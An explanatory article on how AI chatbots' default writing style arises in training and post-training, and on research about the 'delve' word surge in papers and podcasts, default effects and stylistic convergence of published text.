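# Default output style in AI models: how it is chosen, how it spreads and who answers for it

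## What a default output style is and why defaults matter

A default output style is the formatting, structure, vocabulary and tone that an AI model uses when nobody has asked for a particular style. Every chatbot has one, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and regular users come to recognise its usual answer length, use of bullet points, recurring words and cheerfulness. The companies that build the models determine much of this style before users type anything, partly on purpose and partly as a by-product of training.

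Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a note to a manager requesting a week's leave. One model might produce a memo:

> Subject: Leave request, 12–16 April
>
> - Dates: Monday 12 to Friday 16 April
> - Reason: family visit
> - Cover: Tom will take client calls
> - Action needed: please approve by Friday

Another might produce a plain paragraph:

> Hi Dana, could I take the week of 12 April off to spend time with my sister, who's visiting? Tom has said he'll take my client calls. Could you let me know by Friday so I can book the train?

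The two versions contain nearly the same facts. The memo suits a manager who gets twenty such notes a week and wants to find the dates at a glance. It also makes the request feel transactional, and its last line gives a superior a task with a deadline, which could grate in some offices. The paragraph suits a manager who knows the writer and reads messages in full, but it could look careless in a large firm where strangers process leave requests.

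A developer could time a few hundred managers to learn which version gets them to the dates sooner, but the results would not show whether speed should count for more than warmth, or whose office to treat as the normal one. Such a choice is value-laden, meaning that technical grounds alone cannot settle it, because it ranks some people's interests or tastes above others'. The developer cannot avoid choosing, since every answer has some length and some layout. OpenAI acknowledged part of this in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024), which announced a written policy on how its models should behave. The company counted tone, personality and response length as model behaviour, and wrote that shaping behaviour often means weighing differences of opinion.

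Developers and researchers have proposed several approaches to default style. A neutral default is meant to favour no group, viewpoint or taste. A user-adaptive default changes with a user's settings, history or way of writing, so someone who types casually might get a conversational paragraph, while someone who types in lists might get a structured memo. Pluralism is the aim of having models reflect the range of styles and values people hold rather than a single average.

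### Where style enters a model

The earliest influence on a model's default style is its training text. A base model, which has learned only to predict text, picks up the writing habits in that text. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that prediction itself favours common phrasings over rare ones.

Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with example answers, which the model learns to imitate, including their greetings and bullet points. Developers then use preference data, which record which of two or more answers a person or a model judged better, to train a reward model that scores answers. They use these scores to guide the rest of post-training, so if the judges tend to prefer answers with headings, the assistant learns to use headings more often. According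 to Sourati and colleagues, this kind of training has made answers more coherent and better at following instructions, but somewhat less varied in style.

A written policy can guide training. OpenAI intended its Model Spec as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who work on human feedback, so at least at first, the policy was meant to shape the model through people's judgements of answers. After training, the developer can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before every conversation. Users can then adjust the style through settings such as a menu of personalities or a box for requests like "no bullet points".

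The later steps are easy to change and inspect. A company can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon, but a habit that came from the training text or the judges' tastes may not trace back to anyone's decision or to a particular date. OpenAI has said that nobody explicitly programs its models' behaviour, and that the models learn it from a broad range of data.

### The default effect

Default output style matters more if users don't ask for the style they want, and research on other kinds of default gives some reason to think they don't. People tend to keep whatever option applies if they do nothing, which is called the default effect. In its most famous demonstration, from 2003, the psychologists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to confirm or change their status as organ donors. 82 percent agreed to be donors when that was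 the default, compared with 42 percent when it was not. They also compared European countries and found registration rates nearly 60 percentage points higher where the law presumed consent.

In *Defaults versus framing*, Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 1,920 Americans after publicly registering their analysis plan. They found the effect again, even though switching took a single click. They failed to reproduce a second classic result, in which people had accepted notices about health surveys more often when acceptance was the default. In that replication, the wording of the option made a difference but the default did not.

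The country comparison has held up less well, at least as a guide to policy. The Max Planck Society's *Organ donation* describes a later study of five countries that switched to presumed consent (Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales), which found no rise in donations from people who had died. Staying on a register doesn't guarantee donation, because doctors often consult the family, who can refuse. Similarly, a user may accept a chatbot's draft of a memo and then rewrite half of it before sending it.

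*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) is the usual reference for the general size of default effects. It pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice. The average effect was d = 0.68, or about two thirds of a standard deviation between the two groups. In studies with a yes-or-no choice, this was a difference of about 27 percentage points. The results varied widely. The default had a clear positive effect in 46 datasets, had no clear effect in ten, and backfired in two.

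Psychologists usually give three explanations, and the leave note fits each. The first is effort. A user who would have preferred the paragraph has to realise that another style is available and then ask for it. The second is implied endorsement. Someone who has never written to a manager may take the memo as advice about how such notes should look. The third is the reference point. Once the memo is on the screen, the user judges every change against it, so cutting the line about cover feels like a loss.

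Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each explanation applied to each study's design. Defaults had stronger effects when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo. Effort made no measurable difference, though the researchers caution that the ratings were rough and few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. Asking for a different style takes one sentence, so if effort alone explained default effects, a chatbot's default style would have a weak effect. The effect should be stronger if people treat the default as a recommendation, as these results suggest, particularly among those who think the model writes better than they do.

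### The dispute over nudges

It is harder to say how far to trust the figure of 0.68. Defaults are a kind of nudge, a small change in how someone presents a choice that leaves all the options open. In 2022, the evidence for nudges came under heavy criticism.

The meta-analysis *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2021) pooled more than 200 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.45, later corrected to 0.43. Defaults had the largest effect of the nine techniques it compared, at 0.62. Critics objected that publication bias made the average too high, because journals publish striking results more readily than null ones. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three standard corrections for this bias to the same data and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. *No evidence for nudging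 after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) used a different method and got 0.04.

Defaults held up better than most nudges, but the evidence for them was also questioned. Szaszi and colleagues exempted defaults from their warning, citing only the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues. The researchers also overlap, since Johnson co-wrote both that meta-analysis and the organ-donation study, and Goldstein co-wrote the critical letter. Maier and colleagues did not report defaults separately. For "structure" nudges, the group that includes defaults, their correction cut the average effect from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and they judged the evidence undecided. Jachimowicz and colleagues' own check suggested that the missing studies had, if anything, larger effects, though they cautioned that such results need care when effects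 vary as much as theirs did.

There is also a good objection to the critics. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91 percent of the published effects are positive, which fits an average near zero only if a great many negative results went unpublished. The correction models imply this because they assume that true effects are spread symmetrically around the average. That may be so, but it is equally possible that most nudges do next to nothing while a minority do a lot, and the data alone are not enough to determine which is true. Either way, an average near zero does not show that a particular nudge fails.

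Still, effects tend to be smaller outside academic journals. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review, cites trials by two government nudge units in which the average gain was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in published academic work. It also reports a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses in which structure nudges had the largest average effect, 0.40, compared with 0.23 for nudges that give information, although the difference was not statistically reliable. Defaults probably do shift choices, sometimes by a lot, but 0.68 is better read as a high estimate than as a forecast.

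The meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues can't predict how strongly defaults affect writing style. It stopped collecting studies in May 2017, years before ChatGPT existed. Its subjects knew their options, such as donor or non-donor, while a chatbot user sees one draft and no sign of the alternatives, which should make the user more likely to accept the default. Haste may add to this effect, since many people use chatbots to save time. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) found across four experiments that short decision times strengthened defaults that committed people to an action. On the other hand, people care about sounding like themselves, and a daily user has hundreds of chances to learn that a short instruction gets rid of the bullet points.

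### How many people meet these defaults

About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). Pew worded the question differently in 2024, so the size of the rise is approximate. Roughly a quarter of Americans use chatbots daily, including 12 percent who use them several times a day and 4 percent who use them almost constantly, according to Pew's *Americans and AI* (2026).

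Chatbot use is concentrated in a few products. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) shows that 44 percent of adults in the same survey said they used ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini, 17 percent Microsoft's Copilot and 14 percent Meta AI. Every other chatbot was below 10 percent. A change to ChatGPT's default can therefore reach more than four in ten American adults.

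It is much less clear how much of this use is writing. According to ABC News's report on the survey, 42 percent of users search for information, 38 percent do tasks for work and 25 percent look for fun or entertainment. None of these categories isolates writing, since a work task may be drafting an email or creating a spreadsheet formula. People who only search for information still read the model's prose.

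### Three claims that people confuse

Discussions of AI and writing often mix three claims that need different evidence. The first is that AI now writes a large share of the text in circulation. That would be true within a company where a chatbot wrote half the leave notes, even if every employee would still write exactly as before without it.

The second claim is that people's own writing is changing. An employee who has read a hundred model-written memos may start putting "Action needed" in notes they write themselves. To show this, a researcher needs text that people wrote without a model's help, from before and after they began reading model-written text.

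The third claim is stylistic convergence, which means that texts by different writers become more alike. It does not follow from the second. If everyone's sentences became three words shorter, everyone's writing would have changed, but writers would differ from one another as much as before. Sourati and colleagues connect the claims in a loop, in which narrow model output shapes users' own expression and so narrows public language as a whole. The loop is plausible, but each link could fail while the others hold.

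Nor does convergence follow from the first claim in any simple way, as a little arithmetic shows. Say a researcher scores texts for formality, and that human texts have a variance (the usual measure of spread) of 1. Model texts are more alike, with a variance of 0.2, and their average sits a distance d from the human average. If a share p of all texts comes from the model, the variance of the whole pool is

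(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0.2 + p(1 − p) × d²

With d = 2 and p = 0.3, this gives 1.6. The pool is more varied because it now contains two distinct kinds of text. At p = 0.9 the figure drops to 0.64, and the pool is more uniform than it was before the model's text was added. No human writer's style has changed in either case. To find out whether writers themselves are becoming more alike, a researcher has to follow the same people over time, or compare people who write with a model to people who write without one.

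## The word "delve": from model training to scientific papers and speech

The word "delves" appeared about once in every five million words of biomedical abstracts in 2020 and about once in every 70,000 by early 2024. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports these counts from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, along with steep rises for "underscores", "intricate" and "showcasing". Nothing in biology explains these increases, but scientists had started writing with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and it used these words far more than they did.

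Frequent use of "delve" is a trivial part of a default output style, but the word is uncommon and therefore easy to count, so researchers have followed it from model training into journals and conversation. Most of the counts measure how much text AI helps to write. Only the evidence on speech bears directly on whether people's own language is changing.

### Counting excess words

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) measured excess word use in the way statisticians estimated excess deaths during the Covid pandemic. They compared what they observed with what earlier years would predict. Using 15.1 million PubMed abstracts from 2010 to 2024, they calculated the share of each year's abstracts that contained a given word. They extended the trend of 2021 and 2022 in a straight line to 2024 to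 get an expected frequency, q, and subtracted it from the observed frequency, p. They left 2023 out of the trend because AI might already have affected that year's abstracts.

Suppose a word appears in 20 of every 1,000 abstracts in 2021 and in 22 of every 1,000 in 2022. The line reaches 26 in 2024. If the word in fact appears in 60, then

p − q = 0.060 − 0.026 = 0.034

About 3.4 percent of abstracts contain "delve" but would not have contained it on the old trend. If AI is the cause, at least that share of abstracts went through a model. The true share should be higher, because a model can rewrite an abstract without using the word, and some rewritten abstracts would have contained it anyway.

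Subtracting a word's predicted frequency from its actual frequency tends to produce larger gaps for common words. "Delves" was 28 times as frequent in 2024 as the trend predicted, but its gap was tiny because the word is so rare. "Potential" had a gap of 5.2 percentage points. To get a higher minimum estimate of AI use, Kobak and colleagues counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a group. A group of 291 rarer style words had a gap of 13.6 points, and a separate group of ten common ones, including "across", "crucial" and "insights", had a gap of 13.4. They averaged the two and concluded that AI had helped with at least 13.5 percent of 2024 abstracts, or more than 200,000 papers a year. For comparison, four Covid words had a combined gap of 6.9 points in 2021.

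The researchers picked these words because their use had risen, and chose the ten common ones by hand to make the gap as large as possible, so the gap may include some ordinary change in fashion, though probably not much. Between 2013 and 2019, no single word had a gap above one percentage point. The words that surged in the pandemic were also nearly all about its subject matter, such as "respiratory", while those of 2024 were mostly verbs and adjectives that would fit any paper. The 2024 words also tend to appear together. According to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025), 59 percent of the full papers that used "delve" in 2024 also used "underscore".

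The minimum was about 20 percent both in computational fields and for papers from China, South Korea and Taiwan, compared with 5 percent for papers from the United Kingdom and Australia. It reached 41 percent for computational papers from China. For *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* together, it was 7 percent. These differences may not reflect how much people use AI. As Kobak and colleagues point out, native English speakers may use it just as often but be better at spotting and deleting its odd word choices.

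### From a minimum to an estimate

Two of the same researchers have since found a way to get closer to the true figure. Say that AI helped with a share a of abstracts, and that the word appears in a share m of those. Then

p = (1 − a) × q + a × m

which rearranges to

a = (p − q) / (m − q)

Nobody can observe m directly, but it cannot be more than 1. So a must be at least (p − q) / (1 − q), which is never smaller than the simple gap, p − q. For example, Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) report in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* that "these" appeared in 50 percent of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33 percent. The gap is 17 points, and dividing it by 1 − q, or 0.67, raises the minimum to 25 percent.

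With a large enough group of words, nearly every AI-assisted text will contain at least one of them, so m, the share that do, is close to 1 and the minimum estimate is close to the real share of AI-assisted texts. Using this method, Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that 31 percent of abstracts were AI-assisted in 2024 and 68 percent in December 2025, when the figure for full papers was 89 percent. They used only open-access papers, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier 13.5 percent, but most of the difference comes from the method.

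The tighter estimate depends heavily on q. If 95 percent of papers contain a word from the group and the trend predicted 85 percent, the formula gives 67 percent. If the trend should have predicted 88 percent, it gives 58. Holzwarth and colleagues discarded groups that gave unstable results, and their method recovered the right answer to within two points in simulations. Still, simulations can't show whether a trend from 2018 to 2022 is a good guide to how people would have written in late 2025. A publisher's survey from mid-2025 is reassuring, since it found that over 70 percent of researchers were using AI for help with writing.

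"AI-assisted" can mean anything from one polished sentence to a whole draft. Holzwarth and colleagues compared passages of equal length and found signs of AI in 68 percent of those from discussion sections and 32 percent of those from methods sections.

They also found that before 2023, papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers used the marker words much less than papers from English-speaking countries. By 2025 the two groups used them about equally often. This change may be due entirely to text written by models. Word counts do not show whether ChatGPT wrote a particular "delve" or a scientist picked the word up by reading ChatGPT's output. Kobak and colleagues suspect that the second case is much rarer, and nothing in the PubMed data contradicts them.

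### Where the habit comes from

Juzek and Ward found the 21 words they were studying far less often in Wikipedia, news text and abstracts from the preprint server arXiv than in abstracts that ChatGPT wrote. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that ChatGPT learned the words from its training text. They also tested a popular theory that "delve" came from raters in Africa, and particularly from Nigerian English, and found no support for it in a collection of texts from different varieties of English. However, the sample for most varieties was only about a million words, in which a word as rare as "delve" might appear once or not at all, so the test could hardly have refuted the theory.

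Post-training is the more likely source. Juzek and Ward compared the base version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with the version tuned for chat. They measured how unpredictable human-written abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them were to each version. For the base model, the two were about equally unpredictable (1.62 and 1.63 on their measure). For the chat version, the rewrites were clearly easier to predict (0.89, against 1.05 for the originals). Something in post-training had moved Llama towards ChatGPT's style, though not necessarily towards these particular words.

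In a later experiment, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 continue the first halves of nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51 times in the tuned model's, while "underscore" as a verb rose from 4 to 125. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did. It also used 813 of those words more often than the scientists had in the real second halves.

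This is good evidence that the overuse begins after the base model is trained. It doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible, because the tuned model had learned from both example answers and preference data. Juzek and Ward argue that nobody has found that example answers cause overuse. That is fair, but few people seem to have looked. Comparing one model just before and just after the preference stage would be a cleaner test.

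Juzek and Ward tried instead to show that raters like these words. In their first attempt, 201 people in India chose between pairs of abstracts, and the result was inconclusive. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants chose the version without the overused words about 58 percent of the time. Juzek and Ward suspected that people already associated the word with AI.

For the second attempt, the researchers had Llama write hundreds of versions of each of 50 abstracts and threw out any that contained the best-known AI words. From the rest they formed 30 pairs of abstracts of nearly equal length, one with many of the words that Llama's post-training had boosted and one with few. They recruited 400 people, 90 percent of them in Africa, since AI companies often hire raters in poorer countries. They excluded almost half for failing attention checks, rushing or rating too few items.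 Of the 4,039 ratings that remained, 52.4 percent favoured the version with more of the boosted words.

A preference that small could still matter, because training applies it over a very large number of comparisons, but it may not exist. The main statistical test treated every rating as independent, though each person gave up to 20. Juzek and Ward also ran a model that allows for differences between people and between items, but the result they report from it tests whether the preference rate differs from zero, when it should be compared with the 50 percent expected if everyone chose at random. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts 52.4 percent only one and a half standard errors above chance, short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two versions may also have differed in sentence structure or in other ways that affected the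 ratings.

So the case for post-training in general is strong, and the case for preference data in particular is plausible but unproven. The companies could probably settle the second question by searching their preference data for "delve", but they rarely publish those data.

If the preference explanation is right, the raters' backgrounds and working conditions matter. Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters, faced with unfamiliar text, may take certain words as a sign of quality. They also note that raters tend to be young and that nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the models may have sped up a generational change. On either account, the taste of a fairly small group of poorly paid workers shaped a default that people encounter worldwide. Most of the academic complaints about "delve" have come from universities in richer countries. Whether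 the word counts as an error depends on whose English the model is supposed to match.

### News in 34 languages

The rise is smaller outside science. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) compared news sentences from 2020 and 2021 with versions completed by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The model received the first half of each sentence, for up to 100,000 sentences per language. In the English endings, the model used "emphasize" 5,180 times and the journalists used it 16 times. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, including Turkish, Finnish and Chinese.

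He then tracked how often the 20 most overused words in each language appeared in real news text. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, and their use rose by an average of 15.1 percent across all 34. Use of a comparison set of words, which the model and the journalists had used equally often, fell by an average of 4.5 percent.

The results varied widely by language. The overused words rose by 89 percent in Romanian and 71 percent in German, but fell by 33 percent in Persian and 30 percent in Japanese. AI is unlikely to have had opposite effects on Romanian and Persian journalists. The collection doesn't record which outlet each sentence came from, so a change in the mix of outlets could explain much of the rises and falls. The comparison words only partly guard against this, since a shift from sports reports to business reports, for example, would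 affect "innovative" more than most words. Using the top 50 words instead of the top 20 reduces the average rise to 9.9 percent.

Juzek does not claim that AI caused the rise, or that the languages are becoming more similar overall. The list also partly reflects word choices specific to OpenAI's models. When he ranked English words by overuse, the ranking from a Claude model correlated with GPT's at 0.85, but the ranking from a Gemini model correlated at only 0.46. If each company's models overuse different words, the wider use of several models may lead to a smaller rise in each word.

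### Unscripted speech

Speech is better than writing for detecting changes in people's own vocabulary, because they can't paste ChatGPT's words into a live conversation. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words such as "significant" became more frequent in both papers and talks at machine learning conferences. But speakers often prepare such talks in writing, possibly with AI, so later researchers studied podcasts.

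Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, collected 22 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, mostly about science and technology. They took equal numbers of episodes of each show from before and after 2022, so that a change in the mix of shows could not explain any difference. The frequency of twenty words that AI is known to overuse rose by a weighted average of about 23 percent. Synonyms of those words rose by about 3 percent, which was not statistically significant.

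The evidence for individual words is less consistent. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled in frequency, but "crucial" and "realm", both typical AI words, fell significantly. "Align" rose, perhaps because podcasters were talking about AI alignment. "Delve" rose 47 percent, from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words, but in a sample of this size that could be chance. Some scripted advertisements and prepared questions also remained in the transcripts.

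Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had far more data in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, which in its current version covers 737,000 hours of podcasts. They kept only episodes with real back-and-forth between speakers and trained a classifier to recognise spontaneous speech from the audio. The classifier was about 90 percent accurate, so some scripted talk must have got through.

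To estimate what would have happened without ChatGPT, the researchers mainly used a method called synthetic control. They compared each word with a weighted mix of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, chosen so that the mix had followed the same trend as the target word before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, the share of science and technology episodes containing "delve" was 44 percent higher than the comparison predicted, with a plausible range of 22 to 63 percent. The excess was around 30 percent in business and education podcasts, although the education figure was less certain. There was no rise in sports podcasts.

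Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most strongly, 28 became more common relative to their comparisons, 13 of them clearly so. The researchers also reran the analysis with 28 false release dates, all more than 18 months before ChatGPT was released, and found no average rise in the 18 months after those dates. This makes it hard to argue that the words were coming into fashion anyway, a possibility that Anderson and colleagues had been unable to rule out.

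The podcasts can't show how the words reached the speakers. A host might have picked up "delve" from chatting with ChatGPT, from articles other people wrote with it, or from a guest. Yakura and colleagues tested the first possibility in an experiment with 496 native English speakers. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

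The word each person encountered was chosen at random, so the chatbot clearly caused the difference. Whether the effect lasts until the next day is unknown. People pick up words from human partners to a similar degree, so the chatbot differs here only in that one model talks to many millions of people. Together, the experiment and the podcasts are good evidence that model vocabulary has entered some people's own speech, at least for a while. The evidence is much weaker for people who don't work in or follow technology, business or education.

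### After "delve" became a sign of AI

In March and April 2024, several papers identified "delve", "intricate", "realm" and similar words as signs of ChatGPT use. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in arXiv abstracts and found that their frequency began to fall almost at once, after more than a year of growth. "Significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also overuses but which attracted less attention, kept rising. In PubMed abstracts, Anderson and colleagues report that "delve" dropped from about 22 uses per million words in 2024 to about 15 in the first quarter of 2025.

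A change in the models may explain why "delve" became less common in abstracts. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and Yakura and colleagues found that its later models favoured the word much less. Geng and Trotta argue that the fall started in April, too early for GPT-4o to have caused it, and that authors were deleting such words or telling the model not to use them. Their explanation fits the start of the fall. After May 2024, both causes probably contributed, and word counts in written text can't separate their effects.

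In podcasts, use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024, then fell to 15 percent below its comparison in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below in a sample from all categories. If speakers had only been responding to ChatGPT no longer using the word, their use should have returned to its old level, but it seems to have fallen below it. They also don't seem to have been copying newer models' avoidance of the word, since Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in speech for other words that ChatGPT avoids. Deliberate avoidance by speakers fits better, though the 35 percent estimate has a wide range (7 to 57) and relies on a comparison fitted to data from before the end of 2022. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" has stayed elevated.

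Some people may be moving away from the style as a whole. Doshi and Li (2025), in *Writing in Symbiosis*, followed 2,100 people who posted on the chat platform Discord both before and after ChatGPT's release. They scored each text by how much better a recent language model predicted it than an older one trained only on text from before 2022. By this measure, 18 percent of the writers moved towards AI style and 21 percent resisted it or moved away. Another 41 percent changed only moderately, while writing more about AI. The average score rose until mid-2023 and later fell back. Unlike most of the other studies, this one follows the same people over time. But the score picks up any change in English since 2022, including new slang, and it doesn't measure writers' motives.

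A norm can be what most people do or what people think they ought to do. "Delve" was never a norm in either sense, and if anything there is now a norm against it. Even in early 2024, all its forms together made up only about 28 of every million words in PubMed abstracts, and by then some readers already disliked it.

Half of all abstracts now contain the more common word "these", while the earlier trend predicted a third, but hardly anyone would think to delete it. Authors are even less likely to notice the decline of "is" and "are" in arXiv abstracts, which Geng and Trotta attribute to AI. Habits like these can become normal in the first sense without anyone approving of them, because people can't avoid a habit they haven't noticed. Most of the participants who adopted the word "mug" or "cup" didn't realise they had.

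Avoiding these words also burdens some writers more than others. Someone who always liked the word "meticulous" may now have to give it up or risk looking as if a chatbot wrote their work. Yakura and colleagues warn that readers may come to associate such words with low skill or careless use of AI. Scientists writing in a second language, who have the most to gain from a model's help with formal English, may also find it hardest to tell which of its words will count against them.

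## Stylistic convergence on the web and in professional writing

To detect stylistic convergence, a researcher has to measure how widely texts vary around the average and whether that variation has shrunk. The rise of words like "delve" doesn't show that writers are becoming more alike, because the average can change while the variation stays the same.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version in August 2026. The team includes the three researchers who had earlier described a loop from narrow model output to narrower public language. In three linked studies, the team looked for a fall in linguistic variety after ChatGPT's release, had models rewrite human texts, and checked how much a rewritten text still reveals about its author.

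### Measuring the spread of a style

Sourati and colleagues scored each text on five features of what they call writing complexity. Four concern vocabulary: the chance that two words picked at random are the same, how unpredictable the word use is, the number of different words divided by the total, and how many words occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object. The researchers then calculated how much the scores varied between texts.

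Suppose that distinct words make up 50, 70 and 90 percent of the words in three leave notes, which gives a variance of 0.027. After a model rewrites the notes, the shares are 70, 80 and 90 percent. The variance falls to 0.007, about a quarter of what it was, although no note has a less varied vocabulary than before.

This measure covers only part of a default output style. It would not detect a switch from paragraphs to bullet points, or from a blunt tone to a cheerful one. It also depends on text length, because long texts repeat words like "the" and "of" more often. If chatbots make texts more uniform in length, the texts will look more uniform in vocabulary too, and none of the five definitions corrects for this.

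For the rewriting experiment, the researchers gave GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT, with neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), reports that variance fell by 21 to 50 percent, but the results in the main paper are a little less uniform. Variance fell significantly, by at least 18 percent, in ten of the paper's twelve combinations of model, source and instruction. In another it fell by 16 percent, which could be chance, and when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts, it rose by 23 percent. When Llama was told to rephrase the same abstracts, variance fell by 29 percent, so the instruction can matter as much as the model.

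The experiment compares the same texts before and after rewriting, so the rewriting must have caused the change. But all three models are now old, and people don't always accept a full rewrite. Someone who takes half the edits will keep more of their own style than the experiment suggests.

### After ChatGPT's release

To see whether published writing has converged too, Sourati and colleagues tracked monthly variance from January 2018 in Reddit stories, local news articles from the American site Patch, and computer science abstracts from arXiv. They fitted the same equation to each:

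variance = a + b × time + c × onset + d × time since release

Onset is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 after it. So b is the earlier trend, c is any jump at the release, and d is the change in the trend afterwards.

After the release, the trend in variance shifted downward in all three collections. On Reddit, variance had no clear trend before the release and fell afterwards. The abstracts were already becoming more alike, and their variance then fell almost three times as fast (b = −0.0008 and d = −0.0014, for a combined slope of −0.0022). If the earlier trend would have continued without AI, AI can explain at most about two thirds of the later decline in the abstracts.

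In the news articles, the clearest change was a sudden drop at ChatGPT's release. Few people can have been using it to write local news in its first weeks, so it is doubtful that ChatGPT caused a drop that early. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI text in complaints and press releases began to surge only three to four months after the release. In this equation, a fall at that point might still appear as a sudden drop at the release, but the cause could also be a change in Patch's contributors or in the kind of articles it ran.

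In a second test, which controlled for past variance, the share of AI text in earlier months helped predict variance in the abstracts and the Reddit stories but not in the news. The Reddit result is fragile because the test fitted about 40 coefficients to about 60 months of data, mostly from before ChatGPT.

This second test also relies on a detector, Binoculars, which flags text that is unusually predictable to a language model. On benchmarks, Binoculars catches more than 95 percent of AI text and wrongly flags under 1 percent of human text, but its accuracy on text that people and models wrote together is uncertain. The equation for the break doesn't use the detector, so detector error can't explain the change in the trends.

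These results are fair evidence that published texts have become more uniform, at least in vocabulary and sentence structure. They don't show that people now write more alike when they aren't using AI, because each month's figure mixes human and AI text and the writers change from month to month. Removing the texts that the detector flagged would help show whether the rest still became more alike.

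### Clues to the author

People's word choices reveal something about them, and Sourati and colleagues tested how much of that information remains after a text is rewritten. They trained classifiers to guess traits such as age group, personality and political party from people's original texts, then ran the classifiers on the rewritten versions. Accuracy fell by about 0.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

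The classifiers were not very good to begin with, so even a small drop in score removed much of their advantage over chance. For age group, the score fell from 0.351 to 0.260, where random guessing would have scored 0.244. Rewriting therefore removed about 85 percent of the advantage. For the other five traits, it removed between 36 and 52 percent. The real loss may be smaller, since a classifier trained on rewritten texts might pick up clues that these missed.

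The classifiers also erred in particular directions, more often judging authors to be older, male, Democratic and less empathetic after their texts were rewritten. However, the classifiers for age, gender and party were trained on US Congressional speeches going back to the 1870s, so their errors are weak evidence that readers would misjudge a rewritten email's author in the same way.

The researchers also checked which known links between words and traits disappeared after rewriting. In the original texts, women used more negative emotion words than men (d = 0.25), and rewriting cut the difference to 0.09. The correlation between extraversion and pronoun use barely changed, from 0.064 to 0.055, but the researchers treat it as weakened because it was no longer statistically significant. The stronger correlation between neuroticism and negative emotion words stayed at about 0.19.

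The loss of such clues can be harmful or helpful, depending on who wants them. A psychologist screening for depression may miss a warning sign, while a job applicant may be glad that an employer can no longer guess their age. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that the same clues can be used for surveillance and discrimination.

### AI style on the web

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026) measured how much AI text people are likely to encounter online. They took 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, with 10,000 from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. A detector called Open Pangram classified 10 percent of the July 2026 pages as written or substantially edited by AI. Many pages in any crawl are older than ChatGPT. Among pages with a publication date after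 its release, the share was 35 percent, although only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a date.

In the first half of 2026, the detector flagged 9.4 percent of .com pages, 4.6 percent of .org pages, 1.0 percent of .edu pages and 0.8 percent of .gov pages as AI text. In the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT, the figures were 1.1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 percent, which must be mostly false positives. The 2026 .gov figure represents only about five pages, too few to show whether government sites have an appreciable amount of AI text. Universities and governments may also keep more old pages online, which would lower their figures.

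Pew Research Center checked Open Pangram against the same company's commercial detector on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96 percent of them. But they would have agreed on about 90 percent by chance, because both detectors mark so few pages.

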